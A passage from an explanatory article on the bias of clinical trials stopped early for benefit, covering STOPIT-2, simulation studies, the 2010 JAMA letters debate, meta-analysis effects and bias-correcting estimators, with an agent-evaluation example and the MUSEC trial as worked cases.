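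Bassler and colleagues also give average ratios for groups of trials: 0.37 for those with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. These averages overstate how much the ratio varies with event count, because the trials were grouped by the ratio itself as well as by the number of events. The group with the fewest events included only ratios from 0.05 to 0.5, so its average of 0.37 describes only the most extreme small trials. In the paper's full list of results, the truncated trials had fewer than 200 events in total on 46 questions, and the ratio was above 0.5 for 27 of those questions. Averaging all the listed ratios, weighted by their precision, gives roughly 0.6 below 200 events, 0.8 between 200 and 500, and 0.9 above 500, so small truncated trials still overstate benefit the most.

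The evidence gave little support to several other explanations for the gap. Neither blinding nor concealment of the treatment allocation predicted its size, so poor methods are not an obvious cause. Loose matching does not seem responsible either, because the ratio was 0.64 for the most closely matched questions and 0.69 for the least. Bassler and colleagues also considered whether the gap could arise because truncated trials tended to come first, when studies might enrol patients who respond better. The ratio was 0.74 where the truncated trials came early in the sequence and 0.68 where they came late, a difference well within chance.

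Publication bias probably makes the measured gap between truncated and completed trials too small. Trials with positive findings have nearly four times the odds of being published, so the missing completed trials are likely to be disappointing ones, and including them would lower the benefit in the comparison group. The most serious objection is to the choice of comparison group. A letter to the journal, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, called the analysis a scientific and logical error. When the comparison group included the truncated trials, the gap was smaller, with a ratio of 0.85.

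### Simulations in which the true effect is known

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true effect and can subtract it from each result, so there is no need to find comparable trials. In *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials*, Hughes and Pocock (1988) simulated a typical trial of treatment after a heart attack. When the trials followed a formal plan for interim analyses, the median bias was small across all trials but larger in those that stopped early. The bias was "dramatic" when the simulated investigators kept testing until the result was significant.

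The two statisticians published further simulations in 1989. In *Problems of stopping trials early*, Guyatt, Briel and colleagues (2012) call that study seminal and credit it with showing that trials stopped early for benefit overestimate the effect on average.

The 1988 simulations also found that estimates from trials with interim looks bunch in several places instead of forming a single bell curve, because a trial that stops at a given look must have a result beyond that look's boundary. Hughes and Pocock warned that this makes the estimates awkward to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. Walter and colleagues later showed that a meta-analysis can still give an essentially unbiased estimate when some of its trials had stopping rules.

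For a fixed true effect, the bias follows from the design. A doctor reading about a new drug faces a harder question, because the true effect could be large, small or zero. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, therefore simulated a million trials in which the true effect varied as well. They asked four physicians and four pharmacists, all experienced drug reviewers, what to expect from new drugs meant to prevent events such as heart attacks and strokes. The panel's consensus was:

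- 1% of drugs reduce the risk by 60%, as warfarin does;
- 5% reduce it by 35%, like a statin;
- 39% reduce it by 15%, like aspirin;
- 50% have no effect;
- 5% are harmful, raising the risk by 20%.

Each simulated drug fell into one of these categories, with some random variation around the category's value. Liu and Garrison modelled the trials on a real trial of low-dose warfarin against blood clots, which was stopped early and had 508 patients and about two years of follow-up. They chose it because it closely resembled the typical trial in the 2005 survey. Each simulated trial had one interim look and stopped if its test statistic exceeded 2.782, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold for a look halfway through.

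They also ran the same kind of trial to its planned end with no interim look, and a much larger trial that could stop early. The large trial was based on SPRINT, a study of blood pressure targets with 9,361 patients. In each case they kept only the trials with a statistically significant benefit. All figures in this table except the counts and the shares are medians:

| | Typical trial, stopped early | Typical trial, completed | Large trial, stopped early |
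|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with significant benefit | 47,174 | 242,829 | 295,602 |
| Events | 72 | 194 | 588 |
| Observed risk reduction | 54.8% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| True risk reduction | 38.6% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 14.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Middle half of overestimates | 6.4 to 24.6 | −0.1 to 11.4 | −1.3 to 6.3 |
| Share that overestimated | 89% | 75% | 66% |

The typical truncated trial thus overstated the risk reduction by about 15 percentage points, roughly the whole benefit of an aspirin-like drug. The completed trials that reached significance also overstated it, by 5.3 points, even though nobody had looked at their results early. Selecting trials for significance favors those that benefited from chance, just as stopping early does.

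Most of the drugs in the simulation did little or nothing, yet the median true reduction among truncated trials was almost 39%. Fewer than 5% of the typical trials stopped early, and effective drugs were heavily over-represented among them, so an early stop was good evidence that a drug worked. The estimated size of the effect was usually wrong, but its direction was nearly always right, and only 0.6% of the trials that stopped had tested a harmful drug.

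For a single fixed effect, a stricter boundary increases the exaggeration among stopped trials. With the mixture of drugs in Liu and Garrison's simulation, it made little difference for thresholds between 2 and 3, and at a threshold of 4 the overestimate had fallen to 11.1 points. This is probably because a very strict boundary excludes nearly all the weak drugs that had lucky trials, and the estimated benefits of the remaining drugs have less room to exceed their true benefits.

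The results depend on the panel's guesses. A more optimistic mix of drugs left the overestimate almost unchanged, at 15.2 points, but a more pessimistic mix, in which 60% of drugs do nothing and 8% cause harm, raised it to 23.9. Liu and Garrison reasonably conclude that their main estimate may be conservative. They also caution that it applies only to common preventive drugs. Vaccines, for example, often cut risk by 70% or more and would need a separate simulation.

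The number of events again mattered most. The average overestimate fell below five percentage points at about 250 events, regardless of the trial's size or whether it stopped early. Liu and Garrison chose five points as the smallest error that would matter clinically for a widely used drug. Because the threshold describes an average, a single trial that passes it can still be inaccurate. A quarter of the large truncated trials, with a median of 588 events, overstated the reduction by more than 6.3 points.

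The simulation can also be used to check STOPIT-2 once both are on the same scale. A typical truncated trial in the simulation had an observed relative risk of about 0.45 and a true one of about 0.61, a ratio of 0.74. That is close to the 0.71 that Bassler and colleagues found overall. But the simulated trials had a median of only 72 events, and real trials with fewer than 200 events had a ratio nearer 0.6. Either the real drugs were less promising than the panel assumed, or something besides early stopping helped lower the ratio.

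### What happened in later trials

The most direct check on a truncated trial is another trial of the same treatment. In *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial*, Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017) searched for later trials of this kind for each of 207 truncated trials. They found 262 in all, with at least one for 102 of the truncated trials.

In 228 cases the later trial reported its outcome in a way that allowed a comparison. The later trial favoured the same treatment as the truncated trial in 197 of these, and the benefit was statistically significant in 109. It favoured the other treatment in 31, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. As in the simulation, truncated trials were seldom wrong about the direction of the effect. Agreement in direction is an easy standard, though, because a later trial that shows a 5% reduction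 counts as agreeing with a truncated trial that showed 42%.

Nobody knows how the other 105 truncated trials would have fared. Some may have settled the question, while others may have discouraged further research because ethics committees or funders thought it was already answered. Murad and colleagues call the second possibility a "freezing effect" and consider it the most worrying. They found no sign that smaller or weaker truncated trials were more likely to have a successor, so doubtful results were not reliably retested.

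One of the clearest reversals came from trials of intensive insulin treatment, used to keep blood sugar tightly controlled in intensive care patients. In 2001 a trial stopped early after enrolling 1,548 surgical patients, with 35 deaths under intensive insulin and 63 under conventional treatment. The relative risk of 0.58 suggested that the treatment prevented about two in five deaths. Three later trials, each with between 500 and 1,200 patients, found relative risks of 0.84, 0.93 and 0.95, none of them significant. In 2009 a trial with 6,104 patients recorded 829 deaths with intensive insulin and 751 without it. The relative risk of 1.11 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.23) suggested that the treatment increased deaths.

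Early stopping probably explains only part of this reversal. The 2001 trial was among the few to report an estimate adjusted for interim looks. According to Montori and colleagues, that estimate was 0.68, only about a fifth of the way from 0.58 to 1.11. The patients also differed, since the first trial enrolled surgical patients and the largest enrolled medical patients as well. With only 98 deaths in the original trial, chance could also have had a large influence, but nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

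Activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, followed a similar course. Catalog of Bias reports that a trial was stopped early in 2001 because the drug seemed to reduce deaths. A later trial did not confirm this and raised concerns about bleeding, but guidelines kept recommending the drug for several years before it left the market.

Further evidence has supported the results of other trials stopped early. Pocock describes the ASCOT trial, which gave 10,305 people with high blood pressure either atorvastatin, a statin, or a placebo. The atorvastatin comparison stopped early with 100 major coronary events on the drug and 154 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.64. Trials of statins in other groups of patients supported the result, and ASCOT also showed a reduction in strokes. The 36% reduction in coronary events was almost exactly what Liu and Garrison's panel later assumed for a statin-like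 drug, and the trial's 254 events were just over their threshold.

Pocock's other main example is the CHARM programme, a set of trials that compared candesartan with placebo in 7,599 patients with heart failure. At the fourth interim analysis, after a median of one year, 260 patients on candesartan and 339 on placebo had died, a 24% reduction (p < 0.001). This result crossed the boundary for stopping early, but the monitoring board decided to continue. By the planned end, 886 patients on candesartan and 945 on placebo had died, a 9% reduction (p = 0.055).

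Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives 626 deaths on candesartan and 606 on placebo after that analysis. This comparison is biased slightly against candesartan, because more of its patients were still alive and at risk, but it shows almost no sign of an effect on deaths. CHARM already had 599 deaths at the fourth interim analysis, well above both the 250 events that Liu and Garrison suggest and the 500 at which the gap in STOPIT-2 narrows. Chance may have inflated the interim result, or the drug's effect on survival may have faded with time. If the board had stopped the trials at that point, doctors would have had to rely on the estimate of a 24% reduction in deaths, without the later data that cast doubt on it.

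## Is early stopping to blame, or the singling out of large results?

The medical journal JAMA published STOPIT-2, by Bassler and colleagues, in March 2010. That July it printed four critical letters, under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, and the team's reply. The twelve signatories of the letters included Thomas Fleming, who co-invented the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and David DeMets, who helped develop alpha spending. None of them denied that truncated trials had reported larger effects than completed trials. They disagreed with the team about whether early stopping was the reason and what doctors and monitoring boards should do about it.

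### Trials sorted by their own results

Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor called it a logical error to compare trials stopped early for benefit with trials that were not. A trial stops early for benefit only if its observed effect is large, so its own results determine which group it falls into. They likened this to investigators waiting for a clinical trial's outcomes, then assigning the patients who did well to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, which would make a treatment seem to work even if it did nothing.

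They were right that a gap was inevitable. The agent in the ten-then-twenty example has a single fixed success rate, yet its early stops average 82.1% and its completed runs 49.1%. But the analogy is a poor reason to dismiss the finding. A clinical trial is meant to measure what a treatment does to patients, which is impossible if the patients are sorted by outcome. STOPIT-2 studied how far the results of truncated trials are from the truth, and those trials are already sorted by result when readers see them.

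Sorting trials into truncated and completed could still distort the answer, because a completed trial that had a stopping rule tends to underestimate the benefit. Walter and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility*, cite calculations that the underestimate is about 10–20% for an adequately powered trial with one look halfway. Suppose every completed trial in STOPIT-2 had such a rule and underestimated the benefit by 20%, measured on the logarithm of the relative risk. If the completed trials of a treatment gave a relative risk of 0.80, the true value would be about 0.76, and the average ratio of 0.71 would become 0.75. The real distortion was probably smaller, because only 13% of the completed trials reported a planned stopping rule, against 76% of the truncated ones, though some reports may have left the rule out.

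Scott Berry and Kert Viele raise a related complaint in an episode of *In the Interim...*, a podcast from Berry Consultants, where both work. When Bassler and colleagues found a truncated trial among the comparison trials, they moved it to the truncated group, so a second trial that confirmed the first by also stopping early did not count as confirmation. The complaint about the design is fair, but Bassler and colleagues moved only 22 trials, and 424 remained in the comparison group.

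### Can a subset of trials be biased?

Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected to the word "bias", arguing that it describes a study procedure and cannot logically apply to a subset of results, such as those from truncated trials. They wrote that estimates from trials stopped early for efficacy have negligible bias, are correct on average and are therefore "not subject to empirical disproof". They attributed what Bassler and colleagues had observed to random variation. Trials of the same treatment differ by chance, and those heading for the largest final effects also tend to have large interim effects.

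Viele gives figures in the podcast that help to assess this claim. His imaginary trial has 100 patients, a true effect of 1 and 90% power to detect it. He first runs it at a fixed size, then with O'Brien-Fleming interim looks after 50 and 75 patients.

| Trials included in the average | Average estimate (truth = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fixed size, all trials | 1.00 |
| Fixed size, significant results only | 1.06 |
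| Fixed size, p < 0.0001 only | 1.34 |
| With early looks, all trials | 1.07 |
| With early looks, significant results only | 1.15 |
| With early looks, stopped at 50 patients | 1.5 |
| With early looks, reached 100 patients and significant | 0.87 |

The design with early looks has an unconditional bias of 7%, while a trial that stops at its first look has a conditional bias of about 50%. The unconditional bias can defensibly be called "negligible" in many designs, but the sentence in the letter was about trials that stopped early, to which the conditional bias applies. Averaging over a subset of trials is logically valid, and the letter on the next page of the journal cites a 2004 paper, co-authored by DeMets, that has "conditional bias" in its title.

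In the podcast, Berry describes a dispute over the two meanings of bias. He had designed a trial of a medical device with two early looks, and in his simulations the bias was about one percentage point for success rates of 30 to 50%. The group that was to run the trial objected. Its senior member, Gordon Guyatt, who is the last-named author of STOPIT-2, asked how large the bias was among only the trials that stopped early. Berry answered that this was not bias, but the company had to remove the early looks. This is Berry's account alone. Viele, who also rejects STOPIT-2's conclusions, expresses "a little more sympathy" with the question, because someone who knows that a trial stopped at its first look may well want that number.

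### Equally large results in completed trials

Goodman and his co-authors were more convincing when they argued that implausibly large effects turn up in every kind of trial. In Viele's example, fixed-size trials with p < 0.0001 overstate the effect by 34%, even though nobody looked at their data early. In *Interpretation of Clinical Trials That Stopped Early*, Viele, McGlothlin and Broglio (2016) tell doctors that small successful trials tend to overestimate the effect, whether they end early or on schedule. Their example is a trial of electric fields as an added treatment for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. At the planned interim analysis of the first 315 patients, the hazard ratio (which compares the rates of events over time and reads much like a relative risk) was 0.62. With the data then available from all patients, it was 0.69, a smaller but still clear benefit.

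Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had developed this argument in a 2009 simulation study. They argued that completed trials with equally striking results overstate the effect nearly as much, so stopping at half the planned information or later adds little bias. In Viele's example, the trial can stop after 50 patients only if the observed effect is at least about 1.25, and a normal approximation gives an average of 1.52 for the trials that stop. Fixed-size trials that run all 100 patients and report 1.25 or more average 1.42. Selecting large results accounts for 0.42 of the 0.52 overestimate, and the early look adds 0.10. If the smallest acceptable result stays at 1.25, a single look after 75 patients gives an average of 1.46, one after 25 patients gives 1.66, and one after only ten gives 1.94. Freidlin and Korn's claim holds up well in this example, including its restriction to trials stopped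 halfway or later.

Early stopping looks worse when we compare the trials that stopped after 50 patients with the same trials run to the end. Their next 50 patients would have shown the true effect of 1 on average, so the final estimates would have averaged 1.26. By this comparison, stopping is responsible for half of the excess.

Bassler and colleagues objected that the 2009 simulations did not address treatments with little or no effect. This matters more for how often exaggerated results occur than for how exaggerated they are. If the true effect in Viele's trial is 0.5 instead of 1, the trials that stop at the first look average 1.43 and completed trials reporting at least 1.25 average 1.35, so both averages are nearly three times the true effect. But 4.3% of trials stop at that look, while only 0.8% of fixed-size trials finish with a result that large. An early look makes a badly exaggerated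 report of a weak treatment more than five times as likely, because trials that stop there report lucky results that more data would usually have diluted.

In Liu and Garrison's simulation, completed trials selected only for significance typically overstated the benefit by about a third as much as trials that stopped early. A doctor can treat an early stop as a warning even if selection is the underlying cause, because every trial that stops for benefit has passed a test for a large result, whereas completed trials include those with disappointing results.

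### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

The letter from Korn, Freidlin and Margaret Mooney, all of the US National Cancer Institute, defended three institute-sponsored trials that STOPIT-2 had included. The first added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus and stopped enrolling after 90 patients. Three years later, 30% of those who had received both treatments were alive, but none of the others were. The second tested the drug trastuzumab after surgery for breast cancer, and the third tested oxaliplatin for bowel cancer that had spread.

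STOPIT-2's results support the letter on its first and third examples, where the truncated trials showed slightly less benefit than the matching completed ones, with ratios of 1.11 and 1.19. For trastuzumab the ratio was 0.67, but Korn and his co-authors pointed out that two of the three completed trials had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread. The only completed trial with patients like those in the truncated trials had a hazard ratio of 0.42, against 0.48 in the truncated trial they described. The trastuzumab comparison was therefore mismatched, and the reply did not address this. The reply did report the ratio for all the blood and cancer trials in STOPIT-2, which was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.87). That subset includes ten truncated trials, so it is better evidence about cancer research than three examples, and it gives no sign that cancer trials are exempt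 from the bias.

Susan Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming took the most conciliatory position. They agreed that a trial stopped for benefit will tend to overestimate the effect, and said they would not have objected to a paper that urged researchers to adjust their estimates. They did object to using a "modest upward bias", which existing methods could correct, as an argument against stopping. They saw serious ethical problems in assigning more patients to the inferior treatment just to measure the benefit more precisely when the other treatment clearly saves lives. Where long-term evidence on safety matters and waiting would do no irreversible harm, they favoured very strict stopping boundaries or none.

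Their exception matters because correcting the estimate cannot replace data that a trial never collected. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* describes a trial of vitamin E in premature newborns that stopped about halfway because the vitamin reduced bleeding inside the skull. A later review of the evidence found that it also increased the risk of sepsis. Viele's counterexample is the DAWN trial of clot removal after stroke, which stopped after 200 of roughly 500 planned patients. The treatment is now standard. "Modest" fits the bias in a large trial that stops late, but it is too weak a word for the bias in the small trials that made up much of STOPIT-2.

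### The reply and the second comparison

Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori replied for the STOPIT-2 group. They agreed that the ideal comparison would be with fixed-size trials that had no provision for stopping, but such trials are rare and their reports seldom identify them, so every available comparison is flawed. Using only completed trials slightly overstates the exaggeration. Using all trials, including truncated ones, understates it if disappointing trials are missing from the literature.

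They had made both comparisons. Against all trials, the average ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71, and the pooled effect failed to reach significance for 16 of the 63 questions instead of 39. They noted in their reply that Goodman had earlier endorsed this second comparison. They would accept either figure or one in between, and maintained that truncated trials substantially overstated the benefit in any case.

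The ratio of 0.85 also understates the gap because each truncated trial is included in the average it is compared with. A trial with half the weight in that average moves it halfway towards the trial's own result, which halves the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of 0.85 is a little under half that of 0.71, which suggests that truncated trials supplied roughly half the weight in these pooled results, though they were only 91 of the 515 trials. That fits the reply's claim that truncated trials often carry far more weight in practice than theory predicts.

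The letter writers declared more financial interests than the STOPIT-2 investigators, who reported none. Scott Berry was president and part owner of Berry Consultants, which designs adaptive trials for drug and device companies. His father, Donald Berry, was also a part owner, and Connor worked there. Wittes was president and majority owner of a statistical consulting firm. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming had been paid by companies and government agencies for consulting and for serving on monitoring boards. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney reported no financial interests, but they were defending their employer's trials. The STOPIT-2 investigators also had a position to defend. I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), published a year before their comparison, quotes Montori, a member of the group, urging doctors to "look beyond the hype" of truncated trials. These interests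 are a reason to check the arguments, and most of the statistical arguments can be checked by calculation.

### Truncated trials in a pooled average

Goodman and his co-authors also argued that leaving truncated trials out of a meta-analysis would create the bias that others hoped to remove. Schou and Marschner tested this with theory and simulation in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (2011). When they excluded truncated trials, the remaining trials underestimated the effect. Those trials also contained less information than their sample sizes suggested, and the shortfall was greatest where the estimates were most biased. A meta-analysis that weights by sample size therefore gives the most excess weight to the most biased estimates. When they included every trial, the pooled estimate was unbiased.

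This is the same result as Wald's identity for pooled runs, and it has the same conditions. The 100-patient trial with one look halfway and a true effect of 0.5, for which 27% of trials stop early, shows what happens when they fail. With a large number of such trials, the pooled estimates are:

| Trials in the pool | Weighting | Pooled effect (truth = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| All | By size | 0.50 |
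| All | Equal | 0.55 |
| Completed only | By size | 0.44 |
| All truncated, half of completed | By size | 0.55 |

Leaving out the truncated trials biases the estimate more here than either of the other errors. The equal weights in the second row are an extreme case, but many meta-analyses shift the weights in that direction. A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives small trials more weight than their size alone would. The last row represents publication bias by leaving out half of the completed trials.

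The underestimate in completed trials can also affect funding decisions. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* reports a reanalysis by Marschner and Schou of GUSTO, a trial that had a stopping rule but ran to completion. They found that the trial may have underestimated the effect and so made the treatment look less cost-effective than it was.

Bassler, Montori and colleagues, of the STOPIT-2 group, conceded much of this in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013). They accept that meta-analyses of trials with appropriate stopping rules overestimate effects only trivially on average. But they say that truncated trials carry too much weight when they come early and few trials follow, when completed trials appear late or not at all, and when an early success deters others from running the trials that would have corrected it. They recommend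 repeating the analysis without a truncated trial if it has few events but a large weight and its result differs markedly from those of the completed trials. This is a useful check but a poor replacement for the full analysis, because estimates from the completed trials alone are likely to be too low.

The two camps thus agree about what happens when the literature is complete, but disagree about how complete the real literature is. Goodman's side can cite further simulations, including work by Wang, Rosner and Goodman, which *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* lists among the studies that found no material bias. A simulation can include every trial, whereas reviewers of real trials depend on what others have run and published. According to Murad and colleagues, 71% of systematic reviews that included truncated trials did not mention the possible bias.

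### The freezing effect

The "freezing effect", in which a striking result deters later trials, would bias pooled estimates even if every trial conducted were published, because the literature itself would stop after a large result. Suppose that each question gets a second trial of the same 100-patient design only if the first runs to completion. When the first trial stops early, it is the only evidence, and the average effect is 0.84. A second trial, equally free to stop early, would have brought the pooled average down to 0.65. Across all questions, the average meta-analysis would show an effect of 0.57 with freezing and 0.52 without it.

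It is hard to establish whether this happens in medicine. In *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, the protocol for the third STOPIT study, Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013) proposed to look for truncated trials that had no successors. In the completed study, Murad and his co-authors reported that 105 of 207 had none. But they did not count successors to trials with similarly positive results that ran to completion, so we cannot tell whether 105 is unusually many. Time since publication also explains some of the missing successors, because each additional year raised the odds of having one by about 11%.

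The later trials show little direct evidence of freezing. Only seven of the 262 stopped early because of the earlier trial's publication, and another 11 carried out an interim analysis. However, the study counted a later trial only if it continued for at least six months after the truncated trial was published, so it would have missed trials that stopped sooner or never started.

Murad and colleagues think the later trials reflect doubt about the original decisions to stop. If a treatment's benefit were settled, they argue, assigning more patients to go without it would be unethical. The reasons investigators gave were more mixed. Only 99 of the 262 reports explained why another trial was necessary. The most common reason, given in 41 of them, was to study a somewhat different question, usually in other patients. Another 21 cited the need for data on other outcomes, 12 the small size of the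 truncated trial, 11 its conflict with other evidence and seven its risk of bias. Murad and colleagues acknowledge that a trial in different patients does not necessarily imply that the first was wrongly stopped, but they suspect that scepticism motivated most of the trials whose reports gave no reason.

Researchers risk counting every outcome against early stopping if they treat a later trial as evidence that the first stopped too soon, and the absence of one as evidence that the first discouraged further research. A fairer test would follow two groups from the date of publication, truncated trials and completed trials with equally strong results, and compare how many registered trials of the same question investigators abandoned, changed or never began.

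## Which estimators correct the bias, and what does each cost?

Because the bias depends on the unknown true effect, an analyst cannot simply subtract it from the naive estimate. Statisticians have looked for other corrections since at least 1952, and a 2022 review by Robertson and colleagues drew on 145 papers. When a trial stops at its first look, estimators that target unconditional bias barely change the result, while those that target conditional bias can change it drastically and occasionally turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm.

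### Removing the average error over all runs

John Whitehead proposed the best-known correction in 1986. The analyst looks for the value of θ that satisfies

θ = θ̂ − bias(θ),

where θ̂ is the naive estimate and bias(θ) is the unconditional bias the design would have if θ were the true effect. The solution is the true effect for which the observed estimate would be exactly average.

In the ten-then-twenty example, the unconditional bias for an agent with true success rate p is 18p⁸(1 − p)³. It is 0.9 percentage points at p = 50% and never exceeds 2.9 points. If the evaluator stops after the agent succeeds on 8 of its first 10 tasks, the uncorrected estimate is 80%. Subtracting the bias at 80%, which is 2.4 points, gives 77.6%. The bias is slightly larger at 77.6%, and repeating the calculation until the estimate settles gives 77.3%. This correction is small, given that an agent with a true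 rate of 50% averages 82.1% when its evaluation stops early.

Whitehead's correction also depends on how many tasks the evaluator planned but never ran. If she had planned 90 further tasks instead of 10, the same 8 successes in 10 would give an estimate of 74.9%, because skipping 90 tasks creates more unconditional bias than skipping 10. The simulations in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* do not apply the correction after a stop at the first look, because the result at that look is already unbiased when averaged over all trials, including those that continue.

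Many stopping rules are too complicated for a bias formula, but a parametric bootstrap can estimate the bias by simulation. The analyst assumes that the naive estimate is the true effect, simulates the experiment thousands of times under its actual stopping rule, and calculates how much the average simulated estimate differs from the assumed effect. She subtracts that difference from the naive estimate. Repeating the simulation with the corrected value as the assumed effect leads to Whitehead's estimate. Robertson and colleagues note that essentially the same procedure works for very different designs, though it can take a lot of computing. The stopping rule must also be precise enough to simulate, so the method can't be used when someone stopped because the results "looked clear".

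A median-unbiased estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true value. To calculate one, the analyst first ranks every possible outcome by how strongly it favours the treatment. The usual ranking, called stage-wise, places any stop for benefit at the first look above any later finish and orders outcomes at the same stage by their test statistics. The estimate is the effect that, if true, would give a 50% chance of an outcome ranked at least as high as the observed one. After a stop for benefit at the first look, only stronger results at that look rank higher, and the plan for later looks does not affect their probability. The estimate is therefore the same as in a fixed-size experiment, which for normally distributed data is the naive estimate. A report can then truthfully describe the estimate as median-unbiased and adjusted for the design, even though the adjustment changed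 nothing.

The minimum-variance unbiased estimate has exactly zero unconditional bias. The evaluator always runs the first ten tasks, so the success rate on those tasks alone is unbiased over all runs, but it ignores the later data. To use that data, the estimate averages this success rate over all data sets with the same number of tasks and total successes as the observed one. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, the average is still unbiased and has no larger variance.

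Suppose a run continues to 20 tasks and ends with 12 successes. The first ten tasks must have included between 2 and 7 of them, since 8 would have stopped the run. The average of these possible counts, weighted by the number of sequences that produce each, is 5.80, so the estimate is 58.0% instead of the naive 60%. If the run instead stops after 10 tasks with 8 successes, only one count is possible and the estimate stays at 80%.

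This estimate has zero unconditional bias, but it leaves the overestimates from early stops uncorrected. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, the runs that stop early still average 82.1%. The estimate instead lowers the average for completed runs from 49.1% to 48.1%, and these larger underestimates exactly balance the overestimates.

### Correcting for the stage at which a run stopped

In 1999, James Troendle and Kai Yu argued that a scientist who knows a trial stopped at its first look gains little from an estimate that is right on average only because other trials err in the opposite direction. They replaced the unconditional bias in Whitehead's equation with the conditional bias. Other statisticians later showed that the result is the conditional maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable among experiments that ended at the same stage.

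For an early stop in the ten-then-twenty example, this means finding the success rate at which early stops would average the observed number of successes, x. In symbols, the equation to solve is E[X | X ≥ 8] = x. Let r = p/(1 − p), the odds of success on one task. Among runs that stop, the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10 successes are in the proportion 45 : 10r : r², so

E[X | X ≥ 8] = 8 + (10r + 2r²)/(45 + 10r + r²).

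For x = 8, the fraction must equal 0, so r = 0 and the estimated success rate is 0%. For x = 9, it must equal 1, so r² = 45, r ≈ 6.71 and the estimate is 87.0%. For x = 10, it must equal 2, which it approaches only as r grows without limit, so the estimate is 100%.

An estimate of 0% is plainly wrong for an agent that succeeded on 8 of 10 tasks. It arises because the calculation treats the stop as given and uses only how far the score exceeded the threshold of 8. Weak agents very rarely reach 8, but when they do, they almost never get 9 or 10. So if we ignore how unlikely they were to reach 8, a score of exactly 8 fits the weakest agents best. With 9 successes, the estimate would be 87%.

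The conditional estimate does not reduce the error in this example. If the true rate is 50%, it averages 17.3% among early stops, which is 33 points too low, while the naive estimate averages 32 points too high. If the true rate is 80%, the conditional estimate averages 50.3%, about 30 points too low, and the naive estimate averages 87.1%, about 7 points too high.

With ten tasks and a threshold of 8, no other formula can remove the conditional bias completely. Such a formula would have to assign a value to each of the scores 8, 9 and 10 and be right on average for every possible success rate. This would require the value for 10 to be both 1 and −35.

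A completed run is easier to correct because it includes ten tasks that the evaluator ran after deciding to continue. Their success rate is conditionally unbiased, and averaging it over the possible sequences, as before, makes it more precise. For 12 successes in 20, the first ten tasks contain 5.80 successes on average, which leaves 6.20 for the second ten. The conditionally unbiased estimate is therefore 62.0%, compared with the naive 60% and the unconditional estimate of 58.0%.

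| Estimate | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 80% | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| Whitehead | 77.3% | 89.1% | 100% | 58.3% |
| Median-unbiased | 79.1% | 88.9% | 100% | 59.4% |
| Minimum-variance unbiased | 80% | 90% | 100% | 58.0% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 0% | 87.0% | 100% | 62.9% |
| Conditionally unbiased | none exists | none exists | none exists | 62.0% |

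The median-unbiased figures include half the probability of the observed score, as is usual for whole-number results. A fixed test of ten tasks would also give 79.1% for 8 successes, so early stopping does not cause the small difference from 80%.

### MUSEC: corrections in opposite directions

The same disagreement appears in real data from the MUSEC trial of cannabis extract. The trial narrowly missed its stopping boundary at the interim look and finished with a naive estimate of the benefit of 13.7 percentage points. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* applies each method to the trial's data. The calculations treat the 277 patients in the final analysis as the full trial, which puts the interim look at an information fraction of 79.5% instead of the planned 50%. The standard errors assume a true benefit of 14 percentage points.

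| Estimate | Benefit (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Median-unbiased | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Whitehead | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Minimum-variance unbiased | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| Only patients after the look | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Conditionally unbiased | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 19.1 | 7.3 |

Every unconditional correction lowers the estimate, because designs that can stop for benefit overstate the benefit on average. The conditional maximum likelihood and conditionally unbiased estimates are higher than the naive one, because MUSEC did not stop early. Marschner and Schou point out in *Underestimation of treatment effects in sequentially monitored clinical trials* that completed trials' tendency to underestimate benefit has received much less attention than the overestimates from trials stopped early. An anonymous reviewer of the MUSEC analysis concluded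 that lowering a completed trial's estimate makes little sense, since it is probably too low already.

The minimum-variance and conditionally unbiased estimates have a simple relationship. The first is the best reconstruction of the result before the look, given the final total and the fact that the trial continued. The second is the corresponding reconstruction of the result after the look. Weighting them by the information in each part recovers the naive estimate:

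79.5% × 12.8 + 20.5% × 17.2 = 13.7.

So they must fall on opposite sides of it, and the conditional correction must be larger because the later part of the trial contained less information.

In the actual data, the benefit was instead larger before the look (14.4 points) than after it (11.4 points), when 15 of 42 patients on the extract and 9 of 37 on placebo reported relief. The conditional corrections therefore move the estimate away from the result in these later patients, the only ones whose results could not have affected the decision to continue. With only 79 such patients, this is weak evidence against the higher figures, but it is a reason not to treat 17 or 19 points as the benefit that MUSEC really found.

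The conditional estimates also leave out evidence from the decision to continue. If the true benefit were 19.1 points, about 72% of trials like this one would have stopped at the interim look, so the fact that this one continued is some evidence that the benefit was smaller. Leaving out that evidence gives the conditional estimates larger standard errors.

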